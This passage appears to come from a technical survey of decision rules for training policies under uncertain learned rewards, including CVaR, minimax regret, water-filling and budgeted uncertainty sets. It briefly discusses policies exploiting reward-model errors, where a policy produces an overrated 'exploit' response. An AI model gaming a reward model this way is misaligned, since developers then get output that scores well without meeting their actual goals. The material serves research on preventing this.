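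In one test, a robot crossed a plane with gray regions of uncertain value. Entering a region was worth −500 with probability 5%, −40 with probability 5%, 0 with probability 20%, 40 with probability 30% and 50 with probability 40%. The average is 5, but the average over the worst tenth of the distribution is −270. The robot drove straight through the regions when w was high, partly avoided them when w was 0.45 and took a longer route around them when w was low.

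At w = 0, the policy had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than at w = 0.2, even though it was trained to maximize only CVaR. Javed and colleagues suspect that training became unstable because a reward function's weight jumps when that function enters or leaves the tail. But they got similar results with the entropic risk measure, another name for the soft-min, which has no such jumps. The jumps may therefore not be the whole explanation.

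Three further tests learned a posterior from a few comparisons between demonstrations. The table compares the policy-gradient version of BROIL with policies trained on the posterior mean and on the single most likely reward function:

| Task and measure | Most likely function | Posterior mean | BROIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trash robot: pieces collected | 2.6 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Trash robot: steps in forbidden area | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
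| Robot arm: steps at target | 16.8 | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Robot arm: steps in uncertain area | 28.4 | 13.5 | 1.7 |

In the third test, the video game Boxing, BROIL averaged 23.9 points while no other method exceeded 1.7.

The comparison with the posterior mean is the most informative, because both methods used the same posterior. In the trash task, the better demonstrations spent more time in the white area, so the mean reward function assigned about as much reward to being there as to collecting trash, and a policy could score well by staying there and doing little. But many functions in the posterior gave the white area a negative value, so BROIL could do well across the set only by collecting trash. BROIL's caution improved ordinary performance here because the reward functions disagreed about a misleading feature.

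The size of the advantage is less certain. For the trash and Boxing tasks, Javed and colleagues report results for the best value of w, which a developer could not identify without knowing the true reward. The robot arm and Boxing results come from only three training runs each, and the arm's time at the target varied so much that 102.0 and 94.5 are hard to distinguish. The reward functions also had only two or three features.

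### One member that disagrees with the rest

The rules differ most when one member of the set gives a very different score from the others. Take the earlier response that four of five equally likely models score at 0 and the fifth at 30, and another that four models score at 5 and the fifth at −25. The rules value the two responses as follows:

| Rule | 0, 0, 0, 0, 30 | 5, 5, 5, 5, −25 |
|---|---|---|
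| Mean | 6 | −1 |
| Minimum | 0 | −25 |
| Soft-min, τ = 20 | 3.4 | −5.6 |
| Soft-min, τ = 2 | 0.4 | −21.8 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | −66 | −73 |
| CVaR, worst 40% | 0 | −10 |

A single high score can raise the mean without limit, but it can raise the soft-min by at most τ log(5/4), or about 0.22τ, and it has no effect on the minimum or on CVaR over the worst 40%. The variance penalty treats high and low outliers alike and subtracts 72 from each response's score. Because the penalty grows with the square of the disagreement, one badly wrong model can pull a response's penalized score far below the lowest score any model gave it.

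The rules also differ in how they respond to a low outlier. If one of the five models lowers its score by e points, the mean falls by e/5, CVaR over the worst 40% by e/2 and the minimum by e. The soft-min falls by about e/5 for small disagreements and almost e for large ones. The best response depends on whether the fifth model is wrong or has detected a real flaw that the other four missed, and the five scores alone aren't enough to tell. Of the cautious rules here, only CVaR limits a single model's weight in advance. That limit disappears with a 20% tail, because CVaR over five models is then the minimum.

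## Minimizing the worst-case regret

The cautious rules described so far rank policies by how low their reward could be. A reward function that scores every response badly therefore strongly influences the choice, even when the policy can do little to raise those scores. In the running example, no response earns more than 4 under r₃, yet maximin chooses C over B, which gains 1 point if r₃ is true but loses 4 points if r₁ is true. Regret measures only how much more a better choice would have earned under the same reward function.

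### Maximin with a different zero

The best scores in the example, Jᵢ*, are 10, 9 and 4. Subtracting each response's scores from them gives these regrets:

| Response | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

B has the smallest maximum, so minimax regret selects it. Reversing the signs shows why the rule is the same as maximin with each function's zero moved to its best attainable score:

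min over π of maxᵢ [ Jᵢ* − Jᵢ(π) ] = − max over π of minᵢ [ Jᵢ(π) − Jᵢ* ]

The linear program for maximin therefore still works for a finite list of reward functions in a small, known environment, with Jᵢ(π) − Jᵢ* in place of Jᵢ(π). The developer only has to find each Jᵢ* beforehand by solving an ordinary planning problem for that reward function.

Randomizing lowers the maximum regret in this example, although it did not help maximin. If the policy gives A with probability p and B otherwise, its regret is 3(1 − p) under r₂ and 1 + 3p under r₃. At p = 1/3, both are 2 and the regret under r₁ is 1.33, so the maximum falls from 3 to 2. No mixture can do better, because every response has an average regret of at least 2 across r₂ and r₃.

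As Regan and Boutilier point out, the maximum regret is also a guarantee. Whichever function in the set is true, no other policy would have earned over 2 points more than this mixture. Maximin instead guarantees a level of reward, and the mixture does worse on that measure because it earns only 2 under r₃, where C earns 4.

The difference can matter a great deal in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated mouse that should find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in one corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead. The reward function is known, and the adversary chooses the maze. An adversary that minimizes reward can choose mazes in which no policy earns much, which teaches the mouse little. An adversary that maximizes regret must find mazes where a better policy exists, such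 as those with the cheese somewhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is within ε of optimal on every mix of mazes. But their proof requires that zero regret be possible, which it is because the mouse can see which maze it is in. A policy facing several plausible reward functions can't see which one is true, and in the running example it can't get its maximum regret below 2.

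### Finding the policy by adding constraints

When the set is a region rather than a list, it contains infinitely many reward functions. With r for the vector of rewards and f for a policy's occupancy measure, the expected return is r·f, and Regan and Boutilier define minimax regret in three stages:

- Regret of f under r: R(f, r) = max over g of r·g − r·f
- Maximum regret of f: MR(f) = max over r in the set of R(f, r)
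- Minimax regret: min over f of MR(f)

The adversary chooses both the reward function r and the competing policy g. Only the corners of the region matter, because regret is convex in r and so reaches its maximum at a corner. There are usually far too many corners to list, so the algorithm collects the important ones as it goes:

1. Find the policy with the smallest maximum regret over a short list of reward functions.
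2. Search the whole set for the reward function under which that policy has the most regret.
3. If this regret is higher than the maximum over the list, add the function to the list and repeat. Otherwise stop.

The running example takes three rounds, starting from r₁ alone:

| List | Policy | Maximum over the list | Maximum over the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | A | 0 | 4, under r₃ |
| r₁, r₃ | A 20%, B 80% | 1.6 | 2.4, under r₂ |
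| r₁, r₂, r₃ | A 33%, B 67% | 2 | 2 |

The true minimax regret always lies between the last two columns, so a developer can stop early and know how much improvement is still possible. In Regan and Boutilier's tests on random environments with 10 states and 5 actions, the gap between the columns shrank quickly in the early rounds.

The second step takes nearly all the computing time because of the yes-or-no variables mentioned earlier. Regan and Boutilier also tried letting these variables take fractional values, which turns the search into a linear program. The average error in minimax regret was well under 10%, and the error in maximum regret did not grow with the number of states. However, the faster search may miss the worst reward function and so underestimate a policy's maximum regret, which means the developer loses the guarantee.

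### Choosing which question to ask

Regan and Boutilier also use regret to decide which reward to ask a person about. For each state-action pair, they multiply the width of the remaining range for its reward by how often the current minimax-regret policy or the adversary's competing policy visits it. They then choose the pair with the largest product and ask whether its reward is at least the midpoint of its range, so either answer halves the range.

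In the running example, the scores for A have a range of 10, those for B have a range of 5, and all three functions give C the same score. Under r₂ the adversary's competing policy always gives A, so the question is whether A is worth at least 5. If the answer is yes, r₃ is ruled out and A is the best response under both r₁ and r₂. If the answer is no, only r₃ remains, and C is best. Either answer brings the regret to zero without the developer having to find out whether r₁ or r₂ is correct.

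In the experiments on random environments with 50 unknown rewards each, regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. Narrowing every reward's range to 1% or less of its original width would take 350. The policies were already nearly optimal after 50 questions, though proving this took more. When the questioning ended, 67.8% of the original uncertainty remained, measured by the total width of the ranges. A simpler strategy of always choosing the widest range left only 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. The targeted strategy used no questions on most state-action pairs and up to eight on a few.

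Regan and Boutilier ran the same comparison with maximin policies in place of minimax-regret ones. After the first few questions, the regret-based method did better even on worst-case reward, the quantity that maximin optimizes, because it had asked more useful questions. A larger test, with 900 state-action pairs, involved dividing computing resources between two servers as demand changed. The regret-based method brought regret close to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the pairs, compared with just over 68% for the maximin version. But in all these tests, the answers came from a simulated user who knew the true rewards and made no mistakes. If a real user's mistake excluded the true reward function, the calculated regret would still fall to zero.

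### Why regret is harder to compute

For a fixed policy, maximin requires finding the reward function r that minimizes the return r·f, which is a linear program. Maximum regret also depends on the best achievable return under r, which is the maximum of many linear functions, one for each policy. Computing maximum regret therefore means maximizing a convex function, which can have local maxima at many corners of the region of plausible rewards. If 50 rewards each have their own lower and upper limits, the region has about 10¹⁵ corners.

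*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) reports that Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that minimizing the worst-case regret is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every case quickly would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast algorithm is known. Oh and Kim's algorithm lists every policy that is optimal for some reward function in the set, since the adversary never needs any other competitor. Each of these policies is optimal in its own part of the set of reward functions, and the algorithm moves from each part to its neighbours until it has found them all. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of these policies, which made it orders of magnitude faster than an earlier method by Regan and Boutilier. However, there are generally far more of these policies than state-action pairs.

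Planning one step at a time, the usual shortcut for long tasks, can also overstate the worst-case regret. For example, a policy might be able to take a reward of 1 immediately or continue to a second step, where it can take nothing or choose an option worth either 0 or 1. If it continues and then takes nothing, its regret is 1, because the best achievable reward is 1 whatever the option is worth. But when regret is calculated separately for each step, continuing loses 1 if the option is worth 0, and taking nothing loses 1 if the option is worth 1. An adversary who can set the option's value separately at each step can therefore make the losses total 2, twice the true regret. Regan and Boutilier rejected stepwise planning for this reason.

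*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) nevertheless reports that a stepwise method is exact when the uncertainty about each state-action pair is independent of the others. The example seems to satisfy this condition, since it has only one uncertain reward, yet the method still gives the wrong total. *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (Song and Marrero, 2026) gives another reason to doubt the claim by proving that, with independent uncertainty, even checking whether one fixed policy exceeds a regret limit is NP-hard. The proof uses uncertain transition probabilities and known rewards, so it does not settle the case in which only the rewards are uncertain. When uncertainties depend on each other, Rigter and colleagues let the adversary change the model only every n steps. A larger n gives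 a more accurate answer but takes longer to compute.

The linear program is still enough for a short list of reward functions in a small environment, but the problem is hard again if the policy may not randomize. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* proves that finding the best non-random policy for a finite list of models is NP-hard in general, when the models may differ in their transition probabilities as well as their rewards. The paper also considers a developer who can prepare several policies in advance and will learn which model is true just before deployment. In its benchmarks, adding a second policy reduced regret more than adding any later one, often to nearly zero. In the running example, preparing A and C would reduce the regret to zero, since A is best under r₁ and r₂ and C is best under r₃.

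### Regret around a learned reward

A language model has too many responses for any of these algorithms. Wang and colleagues get around this by choosing a set for which the adversary's best move has a simple formula. They begin with all probability distributions over reward functions within a given Wasserstein distance of the learned reward, a distance that measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Since only the mean reward matters, the set reduces to a ball. For one prompt, let r̂ᵢ be the learned score of response i. The ball contains every list of true scores sᵢ with

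Σ |sᵢ − r̂ᵢ| ≤ δ,

where the budget δ limits the total error. Each prompt has its own budget, so if the policy can respond to each prompt independently, the problem splits into one small problem per prompt.

Suppose the policy gives response i with probability πᵢ, and the adversary wants response j to be the one the policy should have chosen. Raising j's score by δ improves the competitor by δ and the policy by δπⱼ, so regret rises by δ(1 − πⱼ). Lowering the score of another response i by δ raises regret by δπᵢ, which can't be more than δ(1 − πⱼ) because the probabilities add up to one. The adversary therefore loses nothing by spending the whole budget on j. Choosing the most damaging j gives

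worst-case regret = δ + maxⱼ (r̂ⱼ − δπⱼ) − Σ πᵢ r̂ᵢ.

The adversary therefore targets a high-scoring response that the policy seldom gives. Under worst-case value, it instead lowers the score of the policy's most frequent response, so the policy's guaranteed reward is Σ πᵢ r̂ᵢ − δ maxᵢ πᵢ.

To find the policy with the least worst-case regret, think of r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ as the exposed height of response i. Giving a response more probability lowers its height. Let t be the greatest height, and number the responses from the highest learned score to the lowest. Lowering t by a small amount ε requires an extra ε/δ of probability for every response at that height other than the first. This probability comes from the first response, at a cost of r̂₁ − r̂ᵢ per unit. Lowering t is worthwhile while these score gaps add up to less than δ, and it has to stop when the first response itself reaches height t. The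 result is

πᵢ = max(0, r̂ᵢ − t)/δ for every response except the first,

with the remaining probability on the first. Wang and colleagues call this a water-filling rule.

With scores of 3, 2 and 1 and a budget of 2, a policy that always gives the first response has heights of 1, 2 and 1. The second response is the most exposed. Moving probability to it brings the first two heights together at 1.5, when the probabilities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The worst-case regret is then 0.75, compared with 1 for always giving the first response. The best policy for worst-case value is an even split between the first two, which has a worst-case regret of 1.5. The two rules respond to the budget as follows:

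| Budget δ | Worst-case regret | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 6 | 0.5, 0.33, 0.17 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

Both rules approach an even spread as the budget grows, but the regret rule still gives higher-scoring responses more probability. The regret policy is the same whether each score can be wrong by up to 1 or the total error is limited to 2.

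The amount of hedging also depends on how many close competitors there are. If the scores are instead 3, 2, 2 and 2 and the budget stays at 2, the gaps add up to 3, which is more than the budget, so the best policy always gives the first response. A language model has an enormous number of possible responses, many with similar scores, so the total budget has to grow with their number to have any effect. If one response has a score inflated far above all the others, the policy still chooses it every time under a modest budget.

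### The training bonus

Wang and colleagues turn the rule into a training method by differentiating the worst-case regret. The result is ordinary policy training with a bonus of δ for the most exposed response. In the example, a policy that always gives the first response gets a bonus of 2 on the second, which raises the second's score from 2 to 4, above the first's 3. Training then moves probability towards the second response until the two heights are equal. If the first response then receives a quarter of the bonus and the second receives three quarters, both are worth 3.5, and moving more probability gains nothing.

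In practice a developer sees only the few responses in a batch, and the most exposed one may not be among them. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with a smooth version, which splits the bonus among responses in proportion to exp((r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ)/τ). They estimate the shares from the batch. In their full method, the budget also grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. This adds negligible computation because training already calculates the scores and probabilities.

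The algorithm follows the theory fairly loosely. For n possible responses, the smooth objective can differ from the exact one by up to τ log n. With 100-token responses, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and Wang and colleagues' setting of τ = 2, this bound is more than 2,000 points. A single response also has such a small probability that δπᵢ would have almost no effect, so the algorithm instead uses each response's share of the total probability in its batch.

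With this substitution, the published formula, taken literally, gives two equally likely responses with the same score a bonus of half the budget each. But if one is 1,000 times less likely than the other, neither receives more than about 0.2% of the budget. The probabilities of long responses can easily differ by much more than a factor of 1,000, so the correction might often be close to zero. Even so, the full method reached a higher gold reward than training on worst-case value in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, so the benchmark is more direct evidence for the algorithm than for the theory.

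### When the proxy ranks responses correctly

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer regret to worst-case value. Suppose the proxy ranks the responses to a prompt correctly but may get the distances between their rewards wrong. They prove (Theorem 6.1) that the regret policy then earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case-value policy with the same budget, because for every m it puts at least as much probability on the top m responses. In the example, the regret policy gives the best response 75% of the time, compared with 50% for the worst-case-value policy. If the true rewards are 100, 2 and 1, the regret policy earns 75.5 on average and the worst-case-value policy earns 51.

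A developer who knew the ranking was correct would always give the top response and earn 100. The theorem shows that minimizing regret loses less than maximizing worst-case value does when caution is unnecessary, but it doesn't cover cases where caution is needed. If the first response is really worth only 1, which a budget of 2 allows, the even split does better, earning 1.5 while the regret policy earns 1.25.

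Regret is also less pessimistic than worst-case value when all the serious competitors are similar, and this argument does not assume a correct ranking. Worst-case value penalizes a policy for every response that the data cover badly. Regret depends on the difference between the policy and its competitor, so an error in an unfamiliar response's score cancels out if both give that response equally often. When the competitors are very different, the errors may not cancel, and the regret bound can be as large as the sum of the two policies' penalties.

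### When an extra option changes the choice

A policy's regret depends on the best alternative, so adding an option can change the ranking of the others. Suppose a fourth response, D, scores 0, 14 and 0 in the running example. The best score under r₂ rises from 9 to 14, and the regrets become:

| Response | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
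| C | 6 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

Minimax regret now selects A instead of B, even though their scores have not changed and it doesn't select D. The mean rule still selects A and maximin still selects C. Decision theorists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Herman Chernoff raised it as an objection to minimax regret in 1954.

The minimax-regret choice can be easy to manipulate. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is best in at least one scenario can become the choice if someone adds a suitable new option. For example, C is best only under r₃, but adding a fourth response that scores −20, 0 and 20 under r₁, r₂ and r₃ makes C the choice. This result does not apply to a variant based on median regret, because extreme scores affect it less.

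One reply is that adding an option changes the regrets of the existing ones only if it is strictly better than all of them under some reward function. D can change the choice only because it would be the best response if r₂ were true. Minimax regret therefore satisfies a weaker independence condition, under which adding an option that is never strictly best doesn't change how the existing options rank. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses this condition as one of the axioms that characterize a form of minimax regret. According to *Maximin Safety* (2015), the condition rules out the decoy effect, in which people come to prefer a product once they see a similar but clearly worse one beside it.

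Another reply is that the principle is not binding. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, cites Amartya Sen's 1993 argument that breaking an axiom does not by itself make a rule bad, because the context of the decision matters. Manski adds that when only one option minimizes the maximum regret, no other option is at least as good in every case and better in some. He concludes that the objection is not a sound reason to reject the rule. His point about other options shows that the rule avoids obviously bad choices, though a unique maximin choice avoids them too.

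Maximin also violates a principle called independence, which minimax regret satisfies. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) compares the axioms behind the different rules, including this one. Independence requires that combining every option with the same fixed prospect not change which option is best. Suppose an older system, which scores 0, 0 and 8 under the three functions, answers half the requests. Averaged with it, A scores 5, 4.5 and 4, while C scores 2, 2 and 6, so maximin switches from C to A. The averaging halves the regrets of A, B and C, so minimax regret still chooses B. Expected reward satisfies both principles, but it requires a probability for every reward function.

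The objection has practical force even for a language model, whose list of options may seem fixed because it can always produce any text. D looks exactly like a reward-model exploit, a strange response that two reward functions score at 0 and the third mistakenly scores at 14. Minimax regret treats 14 as an achievable reward and judges every other response against it. If the policy can randomize, the minimax-regret solution gives A 54% of the time, B 12% and D 34%, while maximin would never give D. A policy chosen by a rule meant to protect against errors in the reward functions would therefore produce the exploit in about a third of its answers.

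A developer can reduce this problem by comparing the policy only with others that stay close to the starting model, which seldom gives strange responses. Wang and colleagues use a restriction like this in part of their theory. It excludes some exploits, but also any large improvement further away, and the developer has to decide how close the other policies must stay.

The 2013 paper on weighted sets instead multiplies each hypothesis's regret by a weight for its plausibility. If r₁ and r₃ have a weight of 1 and the policy must choose a single response, B becomes the choice again once r₂'s weight falls below one half. But the weight applies to everything r₂ scores, so the developer also loses protection in cases where r₂ is right and the other functions are wrong.

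## Choosing how cautious to be

Every cautious rule so far has a parameter that the developer must choose: the size of the set, the soft-min temperature, the tail fraction for CVaR or the weight on a variance penalty. More caution helps if the reward functions are badly wrong but hurts if they are roughly right, because the developer gives up expected or nominal performance for protection against bad cases. Operations researchers have studied this tradeoff closely, and some of their findings apply to learned rewards.

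### Limiting how many errors happen at once

Planning problems often have constraints of the form Σ aⱼxⱼ ≤ b. When loading a truck, for example, xⱼ records whether to take item j, aⱼ is the item's weight and b is the truck's capacity. Suppose each true weight lies within dⱼ of its nominal value āⱼ. Soyster's 1973 method requires the load to stay within capacity even if every item is as heavy as it could be.

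Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, assumed instead that at most Γ of the uncertain coefficients move against the plan at once. They called Γ the budget of uncertainty, and the constraint becomes:

Σ āⱼxⱼ + (sum of the Γ largest values of dⱼ|xⱼ|) ≤ b

At Γ = 0 the plan has no protection. When Γ equals n, the number of uncertain coefficients, the plan has Soyster's full protection. Finding the most damaging Γ errors seems to require a search over all the possible combinations, but their sum equals

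min over z ≥ 0 of: Γz + Σ max(0, dⱼ|xⱼ| − z).

If the possible errors are 5, 3 and 1 and Γ = 2, then z = 3 gives 6 + 2 = 8, the sum of the two largest errors. A linear program can optimize z together with the plan, much as it optimized the target t for CVaR.

The budget Γ also limits the probability of failure. If n uncertain coefficients vary independently and symmetrically around their nominal values, each within its own range, a plan that satisfies the robust constraint violates the true one with probability at most exp(−Γ²/2n) (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2008, *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*).

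With 200 uncertain coefficients, a budget of 43 keeps this probability just under 1%. The plan needs room for only 43 full-sized errors instead of 200 because independent errors mostly cancel. The actual risk can be even lower: if the errors are independent, equal in size and equally likely to go in either direction, their total exceeds 43 only about 0.12% of the time. The required budget grows with the square root of the number of coefficients, so a 1% limit requires a budget close to the full 10 with 10 coefficients, but only about 300 with 10,000.

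Bertsimas and Sim tested the method on choosing the most valuable selection that fits within a weight limit, from 200 items whose weights could each be off by 10%. Full protection lowered the selection's value by 5.5%. A budget of about 37 lowered it by 1.5% and kept the chance of exceeding the limit below 0.6%. The 0.6% figure comes from a tighter bound than the exponential one, which gives 3.4%.

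### A budget in the running example

A budget can also limit how far an adversary may lower the rewards. Suppose r₁ is the nominal reward function, and A's true score could be up to 10 points lower and B's up to 5 points lower, while C's score is certainly 4. A budget of 1 lets the adversary lower one score by its full amount or split the budget between the two. Reaching r₂ requires a budget of 0.5, because A falls by a tenth of its possible drop and B by two fifths. Reaching r₃ requires the full budget of 2, because both scores fall by their full amounts.

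If the policy can randomize, the best choice changes twice as the budget grows:

| Budget Γ | Best policy | Reward under r₁ | Reward if both scores fall fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | A | 10 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 1.4 | A 33%, B 67% | 8.67 | 2 |
| Above 1.4 | C | 4 | 4 |

The first change lowers nominal reward by 1.33 points and raises the worst case by 2. The second raises the worst case by another 2 but lowers nominal reward by 4.67. *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* (Jaradat, Himelic and Patankar, 2026) reports a similar pattern for an organization that buys electricity for local communities in California. Moderate budgets removed most of the price risk at a limited extra cost, and larger budgets brought diminishing benefits.

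However, any budget below 2 excludes r₃. A moderate budget is reasonable if A and B are unlikely to both be badly overrated, which depends on whether their errors have a common cause.

### What each type of set rules out

An ambiguity set is the set of models or distributions that a decision is protected against, and operations researchers use several other kinds. The table shows what each kind excludes and how hard it is to optimize against when the expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities or occupancy measure, as it is here. A second-order cone program is like a linear program but can also limit the length of a vector, and standard software solves large ones efficiently.

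| Ambiguity set | What it excludes | Optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Any score outside its own range | Linear program |
| Ellipsoid | Combinations of errors that are too large, given their variances and correlations | Second-order cone program |
| Budgeted | More than Γ full-sized errors at once | Linear program |
| Moment | Distributions with a different mean or covariance | Second-order cone program for the bound below |
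| Divergence | Distributions that change the weights on the known reward functions too much | Convex problem with one extra variable, a temperature |
| Wasserstein | Distributions that move the scores too far | Linear or second-order cone program around one learned reward |

A box, which gives each score its own margin of error, can make maximin either useless or extremely cautious. If the margins are all equal, the worst case lowers every response's score by the same amount, so maximin chooses the same policy as it would without the box. If the margins differ, maximin evaluates policies as if every score were at its lower limit at the same time.

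An ellipsoid allows some errors to be large only if the others are small. If the errors are independent, symmetric and within fixed ranges, an ellipsoid of radius Ω limits the chance of a violation to exp(−Ω²/2), so a 1% limit requires a radius of 3.03. For 200 errors of equal size, the margin is 3.03 × √200 = 43, the same as for the budgeted set. The ellipsoid also adjusts to errors of different sizes.

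The less the planner knows about the errors, the larger the ellipsoid must be to give the same protection. If the planner knows only their mean and covariance, Bertsimas and colleagues give a limit of 1/(1 + Δ²) on the chance that the policy earns less than its worst-case value over an ellipsoid with a radius of Δ standard deviations. Limiting that chance to 1% requires a radius of 9.95. If the planner also knows that the errors are normally distributed, a radius of 2.33 is enough.

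Budgeted sets became popular partly because they keep hard problems manageable. When a plan consists of n yes-or-no choices and only the costs are uncertain, a planner can find the best plan under a budget by solving at most n + 1 versions of the problem with known costs. A short list of scenarios can be much harder to plan for. For example, finding the route with the shortest worst-case travel time is NP-hard even with two scenarios. Allowing randomized choices can remove this difficulty, as it does for maximin policies.

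Divergence and Wasserstein sets both contain probability distributions over reward functions. With a set based on KL divergence, the adversary can change the weights on functions in the list but can't add a new one, because giving any weight to a function that had probability zero makes the divergence infinite. A Wasserstein set lets the adversary change the functions' scores.

The worst expected score within a KL divergence of d is closely related to the soft-min:

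max over τ > 0 of: (soft-min at temperature τ) − τd

At a fixed temperature, the radius varies between responses. With three equally likely reward functions and τ = 2, the adversary's weights diverge from equal weights by 1.00 for response A, 0.42 for B and 0 for C. A developer who wants the same radius for every response has to vary the temperature.

Bertsimas and colleagues compared three sets (an ellipsoid, a set equivalent to CVaR, and a budgeted set) on an investment problem with ten assets and 300 months of past returns. They sought a high expected return with a low probability of losing money. Solving the problem exactly for eight levels of return took 5.2 hours, while solving 600 robust versions took under ten minutes. The exact solutions had the lowest probability of loss on the original returns, but the solutions from the ellipsoid and the CVaR set were usually only slightly worse.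 The budgeted set was usually more conservative.

Then they changed every past return at random by up to 2%. At each of the eight levels, at least one robust method now did better than the exact solution. The budgeted set's results hardly changed. They describe this as a single but typical random trial. A set that looks too cautious on the data used to build the model may therefore be worth using when the data could differ slightly.

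### Setting the size from a probability

The sizes above depend on how often a developer will accept a failure. The percentile criterion puts that choice directly into the objective:

maximize y, subject to: the probability that J(π) is at least y is 1 − ε or more

Here the probability is over reward functions, so with ε = 5% the policy earns at least y under 95% of them. Delage and Mannor (2010) studied such criteria for uncertain rewards and uncertain transitions in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* and found that some forms can be solved efficiently while others are highly intractable.

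A bell-curve posterior over rewards gives one of the easy forms. Let m be the mean reward vector, V its covariance matrix and f the policy's occupancy measure. The policy's expected return then also follows a bell curve, and the level it reaches with probability 1 − ε is

f·m − z √(fᵀVf),

with z = 1.64 for ε = 5% and 2.33 for ε = 1%. Maximizing this is the same as maximin over an ellipsoid of radius z.

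A developer might instead be much more cautious and make the ellipsoid large enough to contain the true reward function with 95% probability. For a reward head with 4,096 weights, the radius would be about 65, or 40 times larger, because small errors in thousands of directions add up even though few of them affect a particular policy. The smaller radius is enough if the posterior is right. A developer who has only a confidence region around an estimate may still need the larger radius, because it protects every policy at once, including the one the optimization finds.

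Like maximin with a plausibility cutoff, the percentile criterion can change its choice abruptly. Suppose r₁ and r₂ are equally likely, ε is 5%, and the policy must settle on one response. The criterion selects A if r₃ has a probability of 4%, but C if r₃ has a probability of 6%.

*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) uses nested sets, each with its own confidence level, so the choice of policy doesn't depend on a single cutoff. Suppose the true reward function lies within the budget of 0.5 with at least 90% probability and certainly lies within the budget of 2. A policy's lowest expected reward is then 90% of its worst case in the smaller set plus 10% of its worst case in the larger one. This is 4.5 for A, 4 for C and 6.5 for the mixture of A and B. The mixture is the best policy, even though the larger set includes r₃.

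Data can also determine the shape of the set. Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026), in *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, observe that researchers have used budgeted sets for over 20 years without a principled way to build them from observations. Their method starts with a list of cost scenarios and measures how closely a budgeted set matches it:

- α is how much the scenarios must grow for their weighted averages to cover the budgeted set.
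- β is how much the budgeted set must grow to cover the scenarios.

A plan that is optimal for the budgeted set has a worst-case cost over the list of at most αβ times the lowest possible worst-case cost. In the paper's example, α is 1.18 and β is 1.32, so the plan's worst-case cost is at most 56% above that minimum. Calculating β is easy, but calculating α is NP-hard in general.

The theorem requires nonnegative costs. Raw reward scores don't meet this condition, but each response's regret under each reward function does, so a developer could use the method for minimax regret. The guarantee only compares the set with the list and doesn't cover errors missing from both. A simpler approach, from earlier work reviewed by Fairbrother and colleagues, is to build sets of several types and sizes and see which performs best on data not used to build them.

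### Why the guarantees weaken for learned rewards

The bound exp(−Γ²/2n) depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose each of 200 errors of equal size copies one shared coin toss with probability 30% and otherwise follows its own toss. The correlation between any two errors is only 0.09, but the chance that their total exceeds a budget of 43 rises from 0.12% to about 45%. Errors in reward models can easily have common causes, such as a bias towards long answers.

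The optimizer's curse creates another problem, because training favours responses whose scores are too high. In the truck example, by contrast, the planner chooses the load without knowing which weights are wrong. If the errors follow a bell curve, a margin of 2.33 standard deviations covers the error on 99% of responses chosen in advance. But if a developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 equally good responses, the error on that response exceeds the margin 63% of the time. Restoring 99% coverage requires a margin of about 3.7 standard deviations.

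A margin measured on the starting policy's responses can also become too small as training continues. Wang and colleagues show why with an inequality. If h(y) is the size of the reward error on a response, then for any s > 0:

E[ h(y) ] under π ≤ (1/s) × ( KL(π, π₀) + log E[ exp(s h(y)) ] under π₀ )

The last term depends only on the starting policy π₀, while the KL divergence grows as the trained policy π moves away from it. The inequality also holds for signed errors, which can cancel. If these errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ under the starting policy, the best choice of s limits the trained policy's average error to σ√(2 KL). This limit rises from 1.4σ at a KL divergence of 1 to 8σ at 32.

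Rare errors can be far worse than that. Suppose the starting model gives a certain response once in a million times, and the proxy overrates it by 30 points. A policy that always gives this response has a KL divergence of only 13.8 from the starting model. The bell-curve limit at that divergence would be 5.3σ. The developer would probably miss the error at the start, since a sample of 10,000 responses has only a 1% chance of including it.

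### Choosing the setting by experiment

These problems mean that a developer cannot safely take the setting from a formula alone. A practical procedure is to start with an estimate and then test it:

1. Divide the prompts into separate groups for training, choosing the setting and the final test.
2. Score some of the starting policy's responses with both the proxy and the gold reward model, and use the differences to set the initial size of the reward set.
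3. Train policies at a range of settings, including one with no caution.
4. Plot gold reward against the caution setting, using the second group of prompts.
5. Choose the setting with the highest gold reward. If several are too close to distinguish, take the most cautious of them.
6. During training, measure the proxy's errors again on the current policy's responses and widen the set if they have grown.
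7. Test the chosen policy on the third group, preferably with human judges or a different reward model.

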